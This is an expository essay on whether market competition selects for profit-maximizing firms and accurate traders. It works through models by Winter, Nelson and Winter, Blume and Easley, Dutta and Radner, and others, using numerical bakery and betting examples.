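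Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, had made a different objection at a meeting of economists in 1962. Friedman held that it doesn't matter whether managers can calculate the most profitable choice, provided that prices and quantities end up where firms' profits are largest. Simon replied that nobody had ever observed prices and quantities ending up there. To check, an economist would have to know the most profitable position, and would be no better than the firm at finding it, whereas anyone can see whether a billiard ball goes in. Economists did have plenty of evidence about how managers decide, and most of it showed that they don't make the calculation. Simon wanted economists to find out what managers do instead and build a new theory of markets on that.

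Simon was right about the strong version of the selection argument, which says that surviving firms are close to the optimum. The weak version is safer, because one can check whether an industry uses less labor after a wage rise without knowing the optimum. Simon's program also takes a lot of work, and in a case like the bakery town much of the detail would cancel out in the total. But Simon didn't object to all simplification. He thought it was acceptable when real conditions were close enough to the assumed ones for the conclusions to be approximately right, and one has to examine the real conditions to know whether they are.

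### When conditions change

Economists have tested an as-if model only in the conditions where they have used it, and a model that predicts best there may not predict best elsewhere. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares economic models of how people choose between two lotteries with black-box algorithms, which find patterns in data without a theory of choice. The economic models predicted more reliably on new sets of data. According to the review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), the algorithms predict better within a familiar set of data, but the economic model predicts better when the new data involve different lotteries. These results favor Friedman's preference for simple theories, but they also count against choosing between theories only by their record so far.

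Friedman gave an example of a model that works under some conditions and fails under others. He expected that treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors would correctly predict the effect of a cigarette tax on retail prices. During the Second World War, however, the government capped prices while costs presumably rose. Perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the companies made many more. Friedman suggested that each company was protecting its market share and brand, and that a tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government. He thought economists would have predicted this. Perhaps they would have, but they would have needed to know what the companies wanted and how the tax affected them, which is the kind of knowledge that Hausman's mechanic provides.

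The biologist David Sloan Wilson (2012), in *A tale of two classics*, notes that Friedman's three main examples depend on three different processes. Genetic evolution shaped how trees grow their leaves, practice trained the billiard player, and competition eliminated the less profitable firms. These processes adjust to new conditions at different speeds, as do learning and selection in a market. A billiard player may get used to slower cloth in an afternoon, but if we turn a potted tree around, it has to grow new leaves.

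An economist also has to know what the process selected for. Wilson gives the example of a biologist who assumes that an animal forages to maximize its energy intake per hour, when evolution has favored a balance between eating and avoiding predators. Where there are no predators, the two assumptions may lead to the same forecast, so the biologist could watch the animal there for years and discover the mistake only when a predator arrived.

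## When competition does not favor profit maximizers

Friedman made his selection argument in a few sentences, without a model. The economist Sidney Winter tried to build one in a dissertation he began in 1959. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) asked what would have to be true for competition to leave only profit maximizers. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalled that the answer had depended on several assumptions Friedman never mentioned.

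Winter and the economists who followed him identified most of the conditions under which competition favors profit maximizers. Some firms must maximize profit to begin with, and firms must keep their ways of doing business long enough for the market to select among them. Firms that earn more must grow faster, and the most profitable way of doing business must stay the same during this process. No firm can be big enough to gain an advantage by hurting its rivals.

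### The right action for the wrong reason

A firm's rule is its lasting method for making decisions, such as how to set prices or which equipment to use. Its actions are what the rule leads it to do in particular circumstances. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, explains that Winter distinguished the two because selection requires something that lasts. The market rewards or punishes a firm's actions, but the rule determines how the firm acts the next year.

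In the earlier wage example, a batch of cakes costs $82 by hand and $76 by machine once the wage is $12. Bakery A compares the two methods every year and uses the cheaper one. Bakery B uses machines because its owner likes machines. Both spend $76 a batch and survive, while the bakeries that work by hand close. Then the wage falls to $8. A batch now costs $58 by hand, so A switches, but B keeps using machines at $64. An economist who had concluded from B's survival that it maximizes profit would have expected it to switch too.

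Winter used the term "selection equilibrium" for a state in which all surviving firms break even. He showed that firms with rules like B's can survive in it alongside true maximizers.

A does even worse if comparing methods costs money, say $1 a batch for bookkeeping. As long as the wage stays at $12, A's costs are $77 a batch and B's are $76, so strong enough competition will eliminate A. Then no firm is left that would notice when the wage falls. A long period of stable wages can therefore remove exactly the firms that fit the as-if model. It is also hard to say which firm was the profit maximizer, since B earned more every year until the wage changed. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, extended Winter's critique in this direction, arguing that it is not obvious what maximizing behavior means in an evolutionary setting.

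The slower selection works, the longer firms must keep the same rule for the better one to spread. Suppose bakeries that use the better of two methods grow 10 percent a year faster than the rest. If 1 percent of all bakeries choose their method again each year by tossing a coin, the better method will end up with about 95 percent of the business. If 10 percent do, it will end up with only 68 percent. If half do, it will end up with 52 percent, barely more than the 50 percent that coin tosses alone would give it.

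### A model in which selection works

Winter and his RAND colleague Richard Nelson later published *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which includes a model that supports Friedman. As Blume and Easley describe it, every firm has access to the same technology, prices never change, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. The same kind of firm therefore earns the most every year and eventually takes over the industry, which then behaves as if all firms maximized profit.

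Even here, maximizers can take a long time to take over an industry. Suppose they earn 10 percent a year, everyone else earns 8 percent, all of them reinvest everything, and the maximizers start with 1 percent of the industry's capital. They will have half of it after 250 years. If they earn 20 percent and the others earn 10, it takes 53 years. Few industries keep the same technology and prices for that long.

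Firms that search for better methods can speed this up. In 1971, Winter described firms that keep a rule while its results satisfy them and look for another when they don't. Nelson and Winter later made search a central part of their theory, but when firms search, part of the effect that Friedman credited to selection comes from learning.

Nelson and Winter also saw a problem with assuming fixed prices. Prices normally change as firms grow, and the rule that earns the most at one price may not earn the most at another. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had made a more general objection in 1957. If selection is our reason for believing in profit maximization, he wrote, "then we should postulate that basis itself," since selection leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances. In practice, this means writing down how money moves between firms and working out where it ends up.

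### Owners who take the money out

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) follows Koopmans's advice. In its basic model, firms buy inputs this year to make goods for next year, and can spend only what their owners have left in the business. Friedman's claim holds when two firms have the same technology and equally patient owners. If one maximizes profit and the other always falls short of the maximum by at least some minimum margin, the maximizer drives the other out.

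The condition about patience matters because a firm's growth depends on both what it earns on each dollar and how many dollars stay in the firm. Suppose a well-run bakery turns $1 of spending into $1.15 of revenue each year, but its owner takes out 15 percent of the revenue to live on. The business shrinks by about 2 percent a year. A mediocre bakery that turns $1 into $1.08 grows by almost 3 percent a year if its owner takes out only 5 percent. In the long run, the mediocre bakery takes over the local market.

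A badly run firm is also safe if nobody else makes its product. As the firm shrinks, the product becomes scarce and the price rises, which restores the firm's profits.

These owners know what their firms will earn. When earnings are uncertain, maximizing profit can lead to bankruptcy. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) defines a firm's profit as the expected value of all its future payouts, with later payouts counting for less. The firm fails if it runs out of capital. Leaving a dollar in the firm protects it against a run of losses but makes the owners wait for their money, and each further dollar adds less protection. The policy that maximizes profit is therefore to pay out nothing until capital reaches a certain ceiling, and then to pay out everything above it.

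This policy is sure to end in bankruptcy. The capital never rises above the ceiling, and each time it gets there, a long enough run of losses could use it all up before it gets back. Sooner or later that happens. A firm that pays out a steady amount smaller than its average earnings can build up more and more capital, so it may never fail. In the simplest case,

chance of surviving forever = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y / s)

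Here m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting capital, and s is the variance of yearly earnings.

Suppose a bakery earns $50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If its owners discount future money at 10 percent a year, the profit-maximizing ceiling on its cash reserves is about $287,000. A bakery that starts with that much and follows the profit-maximizing policy will last 27 years on average. If it instead pays out a steady $25,000 a year, it has a 76 percent chance of lasting forever. But if the owners discount at only 5 percent, the ceiling rises to about $419,000 and the profit maximizer lasts about 120 years on average, so its failure, though certain, may be too distant to matter much.

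Dutta and Radner show that investors may finance firms that do not maximize profit. If the going return to investors is $1.20 of value for each dollar invested, a firm that could deliver $1.50 can promise them $1.20 and keep the rest as a cushion. When new firms of all kinds keep entering, the cautious firms accumulate while the maximizers fail, until maximizers make up a negligible share of all firms.

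The result requires that competitors can't copy the best firms instantly. Dutta and Radner also concede that the threat of a takeover might stop managers from hoarding so much capital. The failure may be fairly harmless for forecasting prices. In one of their examples, the entrepreneur runs the business exactly as a profit maximizer would until the maximizer would have gone bankrupt, except that he leaves his own share of the profits in the firm. The as-if model would be wrong about his dividends but could be right about how much he produces.

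### Prices that never settle

Blume and Easley found a more serious problem for price forecasts. Suppose every firm now makes as much profit as it can with its capital, and all owners are equally patient. People want two goods that go together, such as hot dog buns and sausages. One firm makes mostly buns and another mostly sausages.

If the bun firm has too much capital, it produces too many buns. Their price drops and the firm loses money, while sausages are scarce and the sausage firm does very well. The next year the sausage firm has too much capital, and the losses go the other way. If prices respond only mildly, these swings die out and the town reaches its competitive equilibrium. In Blume and Easley's example, the swings continue forever if a 1 percent rise in the quantity of one good relative to the other lowers its relative price by more than about 2.5 percent. If prices are even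 more sensitive, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length until it becomes chaotic. In these cases, the town never reaches the equilibrium that an economist would predict by assuming profit maximization, even though all the firms are maximizing.

With four firms, selection can even keep the ones that don't maximize profit. The outputs in this table come from Blume and Easley, but the prices are made up. Buns sell for $2.10 and sausages for $0.10 in the first year, and the prices are swapped in the second.

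| Firm | Output from $1 of inputs | What $1 becomes after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bun, 0.1 sausages | $2.11 | $0.65 |
| 2 | 0.05 buns, 1 sausage | $0.21 | $0.43 |
| 3 | 0.9 buns, 0.15 sausages | $1.91 | $0.77 |
| 4 | 0.3 buns, 0.7 sausages | $0.70 | $1.05 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 0.37 buns, 0.7 sausages | $0.84 | $1.27 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient, because firms 1 and 2 together could make more from the same inputs. For example, if a third of the money goes to firm 1 and two thirds to firm 2, they make as many sausages as firm 4 and more buns. But firms 1 and 2 each specialize in one product and lose most of their capital whenever that product is cheap. Firm 4 makes some of each and survives the bad years. When prices in the model are sensitive enough, only firms 3 and 4 survive. An entrepreneur who then discovers firm 1's technology will lose everything, even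 if he starts with a third of the industry's capital.

If firms 1 and 2 merged, they would drive out the other two. Someone would then decide how to divide the money between buns and sausages, a decision no one makes when each firm just reinvests its own earnings.

In most real economies, investors can move money from one firm to another. If they all foresaw prices correctly, they would fund only the best firms from the start, and the economy would be efficient without selection. Investors who are wrong can keep bad firms in business until their own money runs out, and whether it runs out depends on selection among investors. In an example by Blume and Easley, the better-informed investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, and he ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than 99.94 percent of it. They chose his investment rule to show that selection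 can fail, and with other rules he could end up with all the wealth whatever his starting share. But the example shows that Friedman's result can fail when firms have access to outside money, which he treated as an exception.

### Hurting a rival more than yourself

So far, each firm has taken the market price as given. A firm large enough to move the price can also harm its competitors. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that such a firm may improve its chances of survival relative to its competitors by giving up some profit, if they lose more than it does.

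Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs $1 to make, and the price is $13 minus their total output. Firm A always makes 6 units. Firm B's most profitable response is to make 3, so the price is $4, and A earns $18 while B earns $9. A isn't maximizing its profit. If it had made 4.5 units while B still made 3, A would have earned $20.25 and B $13.50. Making 6 units instead lowers A's profit by $2.25 and B's by $4.50.

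A's lead over B is always

(P − c)(a − b)

where P is the price, c is the cost of a unit, and a and b are the two outputs. The larger firm earns more when the price is above cost and loses more when the price is below cost. If A makes 6 and B makes less, total output is below 12, the price is above $1, and A is the larger firm. If B makes more than 6, the price is below $1 and A is the smaller firm. A is therefore ahead either way. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, prove that no other output guarantees that a firm will never fall behind.

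If both firms make 6 units, the price is $1 and neither makes a profit. Two ordinary profit maximizers would each make 4 units and earn $16. Amir and colleagues imagine a company that owns both plants and gives a bonus to whichever manager earns more. The managers compete so hard for the bonus that the company makes no profit. The effect is weaker when the two products are less alike. If an extra unit from one plant lowers the other's price by 50 cents instead of a dollar, each plant earns $18 under the bonus scheme, against about $23 if the managers maximized profit.

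Spite of this kind helps a firm only if success depends on doing better than a few particular rivals. If firms close only when they lose money, B survives on its $9. With hundreds of firms, one firm's extra output hardly affects the price. But Schaffer's argument applies where lenders or investors support only the best performer in a small group. An economist who assumed perfect competition would then correctly predict a price equal to cost, even though that assumption seems absurd with two firms.

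### Copying whoever earned the most

Vega-Redondo (1996) showed that imitation leads to the same outcome. In his model, firms copy whichever of them has done best and occasionally try something at random. Suppose the two firms start at 4 units each, earning $16 each, and one happens to try 5. The price falls to $4, so it earns $15 while the other earns $12. It earns a dollar less than before but more than its rival, so the rival copies it. At 5 units each, both earn $10. If one then tries 6, it earns $6 and the other $5, so the rival copies it again. At 6 units each, their profits have fallen from $16 to zero. If one then tries 7, it loses $7 while the other loses $6, so the rival does not copy it.

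According to *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001), the result also holds in other situations, including the use of a shared resource such as a fishery.

But Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that the theory can fail if firms' fixed costs differ even slightly. Suppose two firms each make 6 units, but one pays $5 less in rent. If that firm cuts its output to 5, it still earns more than the other, which copies the cut because it credits the higher profit to the lower output instead of the lower rent. Over time, firms that imitate like this can move through every possible level of output.

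They then tested this with 45 students, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how the game worked, but after every round they saw what each member of their group had chosen and earned. The group's total profit was highest if each player produced 20, and the equilibrium for players who maximize their own profits was 30 each. The competitive forecast was 40 each, where price equals cost. The students produced about 34 on average, and their most common choice was 40. Giving one player in each group a fixed bonus had no significant effect, although computer simulations of imitation had predicted that it would raise profits by more than a third. So the competitive forecast did reasonably well, but simple imitation can't fully explain the results. In the published version of the paper, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) attribute the students' behavior to a mix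 of imitation and other kinds of learning.

Friedman, Huck and colleagues later ran a similar game for 1,200 rounds. The players were drawn to imitation at first but learned to do better. Output rose to competitive levels within about 50 rounds, then began to fall, and the players eventually colluded. An economist who stopped watching after 50 rounds would have concluded that perfect competition was an excellent model of these markets.

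### How strong is selection among real firms?

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which it would not if selection quickly removed those that use their inputs badly. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2011) reports that in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th with the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found a ratio of more than five to one in China and India.

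These gaps don't prove that the less productive firms fail to maximize profit. They may be doing their best with older equipment or a worse location, and some of the difference is probably measurement error. Evidence on management is more direct. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain on how well they monitored production, set targets and rewarded good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak. These results are what one would expect if selection works but is slow.

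Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with large Indian textile firms to test whether better management caused higher profits, which a survey can't show. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports that free advice from consultants raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, mainly through better quality, less waste and smaller inventories. The firms had evidently been missing out on a good deal of profit, yet competition had not driven them out of business. One reason was that owners did not trust outsiders to run their plants, so a firm's size depended more on how many male relatives the owner had than on how well he managed it. In terms of the theory, profit was not turning into growth. About nine years after the experiment, the plants that had received advice had dropped roughly half of the new practices but were still better managed than the others. Few of the practices had spread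 to other firms.

The importance of entry and exit varies greatly by industry. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labor productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from productive new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed, a process close to the selection Alchian described. In the economy as a whole, however, existing firms appear to matter more. *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, attributes most productivity growth in American businesses between 1983 and 2013 to existing firms, largely through improvements to their own products, which are closer to learning than to selection.

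Studies of this kind usually measure productivity by revenue, which makes a firm that charges high prices look efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) therefore looked at industries with separate data on prices and quantities. They found that a plant's survival depended on demand for its product as well as its efficiency. An inefficient plant with loyal customers could outlast an efficient one without them, as one should expect when selection is based on profit.

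Selection in the United States also seems to have weakened. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that productivity differences between businesses had grown in recent decades, but employment had become less responsive to them. Productive businesses still tended to expand and unproductive ones to shrink, but by less than before.

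## Which beliefs and learning rules survive in asset markets

A badly run textile firm can last for decades if its better-run rivals don't use their profits to grow. Traders who bet against each other have less protection, because whatever one loses, another gains and can bet again. The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast prices better than average would therefore grow rich. Their forecasts would then have more influence on the price and bring it closer to the true value. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, note that nobody tested arguments like this with a formal model until much later. In the models that followed, a trader survives if his share of the market's wealth doesn't shrink to zero in the long run, and otherwise vanishes.

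### Ann and Ben bet on the rain

Suppose that in every round it either rains or stays dry, and the chance of rain is always 0.6. Traders can buy two securities. One pays $1 only if it rains, and the other pays $1 only if it stays dry. Economists call these Arrow securities. A market is complete if traders can buy such a security for every possible state of the world, or build one from other assets. In a complete market, any two traders who disagree about the odds can bet on them.

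Ann knows the true chance of rain and always puts 60 percent of her wealth on rain and 40 percent on dry weather. Ben thinks the chance is 0.5 and splits his wealth evenly. Each starts with $50, and there are 100 securities of each kind. Together they spend $55 on rain, so a rain security costs 55 cents and a dry one costs 45 cents. If it rains, Ann ends the round with $54.55 and Ben with $45.45. If it stays dry, Ann ends with $44.44 and Ben with $55.56. They then bet all of their new wealth in the next round.

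The price of a security is always the average fraction that traders bet on its state, weighted by their wealth. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that one can ignore prices when comparing two traders, because both pay the same ones. Let a_s be the fraction of her wealth that Ann bets on state s, and b_s the fraction that Ben bets. Whenever s occurs, the ratio of her wealth to his changes by a factor of a_s / b_s, which is 1.2 for rain and 0.8 for dry weather. If q_s is the true probability of s, then over many rounds the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average per round of

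Σ q_s log(a_s / b_s) = I_q(b) − I_q(a)

where

I_q(a) = Σ q_s log(q_s / a_s)

The first equation holds because log(a_s / b_s) equals log(q_s / b_s) minus log(q_s / a_s). I_q(a), the relative entropy of Ann's bets, measures how far they are from the true probabilities. It is zero if her bets match those probabilities exactly and positive otherwise, so no fixed way of betting does better in the long run than betting the true probabilities.

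Ann's relative entropy is zero, and Ben's is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020. If it rains in 60 of the first 100 rounds, the ratio of her wealth to his grows by a factor of about 7.5, and she has 88 percent of the money. Ben still has about an 18 percent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, which happens if it rains in 55 or fewer of them. After 1,000 rounds, the probability that he is ahead is less than one in a thousand.

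Markets select against small errors much more slowly than large ones, and halving an error makes selection take roughly four times as long. Ann typically needs about 230 rounds to become 100 times as rich as Ben. If Ben believed the chance was 0.55, she would need about 900 rounds, and if he believed it was 0.59, about 22,000.

Wealth shares change according to Bayes's rule, the formula a statistician uses to update his confidence in competing hypotheses. If a statistician initially thought Ann and Ben equally likely to be right, after one rainy round he would give Ann's belief a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or 54.55 percent, which is also Ann's new share of the wealth. Blume and Easley describe the whole market as a Bayesian learner. But its only hypotheses are its traders' beliefs, so if one trader is closer to the truth than all the others, the price ends up exactly as accurate as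 that trader.

This can make the price less accurate. Suppose Ben trades with someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.75, and each has half the wealth. Rain then costs 62.5 cents, close to the correct 60. But Ben's relative entropy is 0.020 and his rival's is 0.054, so Ben ends up with almost all the wealth and the price falls to about 50 cents. If the rival instead put the chance at about 0.695, he and Ben would be equally far from the truth by this measure. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that both traders then survive and the price never settles. Here it would keep swinging between values near 50 and 69.5 cents.

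### Knowing the odds and losing anyway

Carl also knows the odds, but he wants the highest expected return. When rain costs 55 cents, a dollar bet on rain returns $1.09 on average and a dollar bet on dry weather returns 89 cents, so he puts everything on rain and loses it all in the first dry round. If the price stayed at 55 cents for 20 rounds, his expected wealth would grow to 5.7 times what he started with, but only because he would have a one-in-27,000 chance of multiplying his money by about 156,000. He would almost certainly end up with nothing. As Easley and colleagues point out, a trader who keeps betting nothing on some state vanishes from the market, however good his forecasts are.

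In 1956, John Kelly worked out how a gambler should bet to make his wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. In Ann and Ben's market, the Kelly rule is to maximize Σ q_s log(a_s / p_s), where p_s is the price of security s. Prices only subtract a constant from this sum, so the best choice is a_s = q_s at any prices. A Kelly bettor who is sure of the probabilities, like Ann, doesn't need to look at prices.

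In 1992 Blume and Easley published a model in which traders could follow almost any rule for how much to save and how to invest their savings. They later summarized the result as saying that the rule whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate ends up with all the wealth. A trader follows such a rule if he bets in proportion to the true probabilities and saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else. He behaves like someone with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same.

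Other tastes are just as rational, and traders who have them can lose. Suppose Dora values w dollars at w^(2/3), which makes her bolder than Ann, and Ben has nearly all the wealth, so that rain costs 50 cents. Dora knows that the chance is 0.6, and to maximize her expected utility in the next round she puts 77 percent of her money on rain. Her wealth relative to Ben's rises by 54 percent when it rains and falls by 54 percent when it doesn't. It typically shrinks by about 5 percent a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 1/200 of what it was. Dora is right about the weather and Ben is wrong, yet he drives her out. (If she started with most of the wealth, the price would be close to 60 cents, and she would have much less reason to gamble.)

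### Noise traders

A noise trader mistakes worthless information, such as a stockbroker's hunch, for something that predicts prices. Friedman argued that noise traders lose money to better-informed traders and so can't affect prices much or for long. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which noise traders can earn more on average than rational investors.

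The model has two assets that always pay the same dividend, r. Anyone can create more of the first asset or turn it back into goods, so its price stays at 1. The second asset is in fixed supply. Investors buy assets when young and sell them to the next generation when old. Each generation of noise traders overestimates the second asset's future price by a random amount ρ, which is negative when they are pessimistic. The asset's price is

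p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

Here μ is the share of noise traders, ρ* is their average error, σ² is the variance of their errors, and γ is everyone's aversion to risk. The second term is the effect of the current noise traders' mood on the price, and the third is the effect of noise traders' average optimism. The last term is a discount for risk. A rational investor knows that the asset is worth 1, but she will have to sell it to a generation that may be gloomier than this one, so she won't buy much even when it is cheap. If noise traders are somewhat optimistic on average, they hold more of the discounted asset than rational investors do and may earn a higher average return.

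Carl's ruin shows why a higher average return doesn't guarantee survival. The basic model can't show whether noise traders survive, because it fixes their share. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, therefore studied noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are. They found that these traders could come to hold most of the wealth, with a probability close to one, despite taking too much risk and consuming more.

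Blume and Easley raised two objections to the 1991 model. The first is that its noise traders don't affect prices, so they aren't really trading with the rational investors. If noise traders came to dominate a real market, the price would reflect their mistakes, and the rational investors could bet against them. The second is that the argument needs an infinitely large group, in which a few lucky members can always make up for the rest.

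Suppose, as an extreme case, that a million reckless traders start with $1 each, and in every round each bets everything on a separate coin that doubles the bet with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. A million careful traders start with the same amount and have similar coins but follow the Kelly rule. After 20 rounds, about 37 reckless traders are left with about $1 million each, and as a group they hold roughly 95 percent of all the wealth. Their share would keep rising if there were infinitely many traders, but with only a million reckless traders, the chance that any of them has money left after 40 rounds is about 1 in 750.

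The objections weaken the claim that noise traders survive. They do less to weaken the 1990 paper's main point, which is that prices can be wrong for a long time if the investors who know better have to sell soon.

### Why taste for risk can stop mattering

In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni studied an economy in which people trade shares in trees with uncertain harvests. He found that if some traders have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive among equally patient traders. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to all complete markets where total resources stay within fixed limits. In these markets, only beliefs and patience determine who survives, so Dora's boldness shouldn't hurt her.

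Unlike the traders in the 1992 model, these traders choose how much to save, and they plan for an endless future. In a complete market, they can in effect buy consumption for every possible sequence of weather. Ben sells his claims on sequences he considers very unlikely and buys more consumption in those he considers likely. Because he expects it to rain half the time in the long run, he buys consumption in sequences that don't happen.

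The condition for a trade that satisfies both Ann and Ben is

u′_B(c_B) / u′_A(c_A) = k (β_A / β_B)^t (P_A / P_B)

where c is consumption and u′ is marginal utility, the value of consuming a little more. β is a trader's discount factor, the weight that he gives to consumption one round later, and t is the number of rounds. P is the probability that the trader gave in advance to the weather that actually occurred, and k depends on starting wealth. After 100 rounds with 60 rainy ones, P_A / P_B is the familiar 7.5, and it keeps growing. Ann can't consume more than the economy's total, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. The left side can therefore grow without limit only if Ben's consumption shrinks to nothing.

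Risk aversion appears only on the left side, where it affects how fast this happens. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. If they start with equal consumption, Ann consumes 7.5^(1/γ) times as much as Ben after those 100 rounds. That is 2.7 times as much if γ is 2, and 56 times if γ is 1/2.

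When traders choose how much to save, Dora can gain on Ben despite her gambling. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.8 and Ben has logarithmic utility, so he saves 80 percent of his wealth each round. Dora expects to do very well from rain securities at 50 cents, so she saves about 90 percent. Her gambling still costs her about 5 percent a round relative to Ben, but she saves 12 percent more than he does, so her relative wealth grows by about 6 percent. In the 1992 model, saving was a fixed part of each trader's rule, so nothing offset her gambling.

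Impatience can still ruin a trader with correct beliefs, just as the owner's taking out too much money ruined the well-run bakery. Blume and Easley define a survival index, log β − I_q, and show that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If Ann's discount factor β is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Ann vanishes, and the price of rain goes to 50 cents.

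### Markets in which correct beliefs lose

Taste for risk matters again if the economy keeps growing. Blume and Easley find that growth of g per round adds (1 − γ)g to the survival index. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally patient, but her γ is 2 and his is 1. If growth exceeds about 2 percent a round, Ben survives and Ann vanishes. This is mainly because a high γ, besides making Ann averse to risk, makes her unwilling to be much poorer now than later, so she spends more of her wealth while the economy is still small. According to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), a similar exception applies when there are very many tiny traders, because one of them can become enormously richer even if the economy doesn't grow.

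When markets are incomplete, a trader with wrong beliefs can gain wealth relative to one with correct beliefs. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders can buy only one asset, which always doubles their money. The first trader knows this, while the second is sure that it will triple his. Both have a γ of 1/2 and the same discount factor. The informed trader saves a quarter of her wealth each round, and the optimist saves three-eighths because he expects a higher return. They earn the same return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers rises by half each round. If they start out equal, she has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth after ten rounds. She can't bet against his mistake, because no security pays only if the asset fails to triple. In a more complicated version by Blume and Easley, adding such securities reverses the result and the optimist vanishes.

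*Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2006) found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs regardless of how patient traders are. But according to Blume and Easley, Sandroni noted that these markets still favor a trader with correct expectations and logarithmic utility. Such a trader follows the Kelly rule, so that rule is a safer way to survive than correct beliefs alone.

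All of these traders live forever. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a market in which traders die and new ones replace them. The price depends on the rich, who got rich by being right in the past. People with more accurate beliefs about the present tend to die before making much money from them. Because selection removes small errors slowly, traders' limited lifespans seriously weaken it in markets of human investors.

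### Low regret is not enough

Ann and Ben never change their minds. Easley and colleagues studied traders who learn, comparing two kinds of learner. A Bayesian, the standard learner in economics, starts with a list of possible models and a prior, which gives each model a weight. After every round she updates the weights by Bayes's rule, and she divides her bets in proportion to the weighted average of the models' probabilities. A no-regret learner, from computer science, doesn't need a list of models or assume that outcomes have fixed probabilities. Regret is how much worse a learner has done than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight, and this learner's average regret per round approaches zero whatever happens.

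If we measure performance by the logarithm of wealth, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max_a Σ log a(s_t) − Σ log a_t(s_t)

Here s_t is the state that occurred in round t, a_t(s_t) is the fraction the learner bet on it, and a is any set of bets repeated every round. Even Ann has some regret. If it rains in 65 of 100 rounds, she would have done better to bet 65 percent on rain, and her regret is about 0.53. On average, the regret of someone who knows the probabilities approaches (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of states.

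We compare both traders with the same best strategy, so it cancels out when we subtract one trader's regret from the other's:

log(w_A / w_B) = R_B(T) − R_A(T) + constant

The constant reflects their starting wealth. The equation holds after every round and leads to the main theorem, which is that a trader survives if and only if his regret stays within a fixed amount of every rival's. A learner whose regret grows steadily relative to a rival's will vanish, even if his average regret per round is close to zero.

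For example, suppose a learner bets the fraction (rainy rounds so far + 1) / (rounds so far + 2) on rain. His bets approach the true probability of 0.6, and his regret grows like half the logarithm of T, which is excellent by the standards of computer science. But his losses relative to Ann keep adding up. If they start out equally rich and it rains in 60 percent of rounds, he has about an eighth of her wealth after 100 rounds, 1/81 after 10,000 and 1/810 after a million.

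Bayesian learners can avoid this. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on three models does exactly as well as a fund that splits its money equally among them and bets each third according to one model. If one of the models is correct, the fund always has at least a third of what it would have had by betting everything according to that model from the start. Its regret therefore exceeds Ann's by at most log 3, and it survives. The learner in the last paragraph has no such guaranteed minimum, so the Bayesian drives him out.

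He is also a Bayesian, but he considers every chance of rain between 0 and 1, so no single possibility gets a fixed share of the money. Such Bayesians learn more slowly the more unknown numbers they have to estimate, and Blume and Easley had already shown that markets select against those who learn more slowly.

### A list that leaves out the truth

If the nearest model on a Bayesian's list is 0.61 instead of 0.6, she quickly settles on it for good and then loses about 0.0002 a round compared with Ann. If it rains in 60 percent of rounds, the learner who bets past frequencies takes about 23,000 rounds to overtake her. After 100,000 rounds he is about 5 million times as rich. At one round per trading day, 23,000 rounds take about 90 years, but an algorithm that trades once a second completes them in a day.

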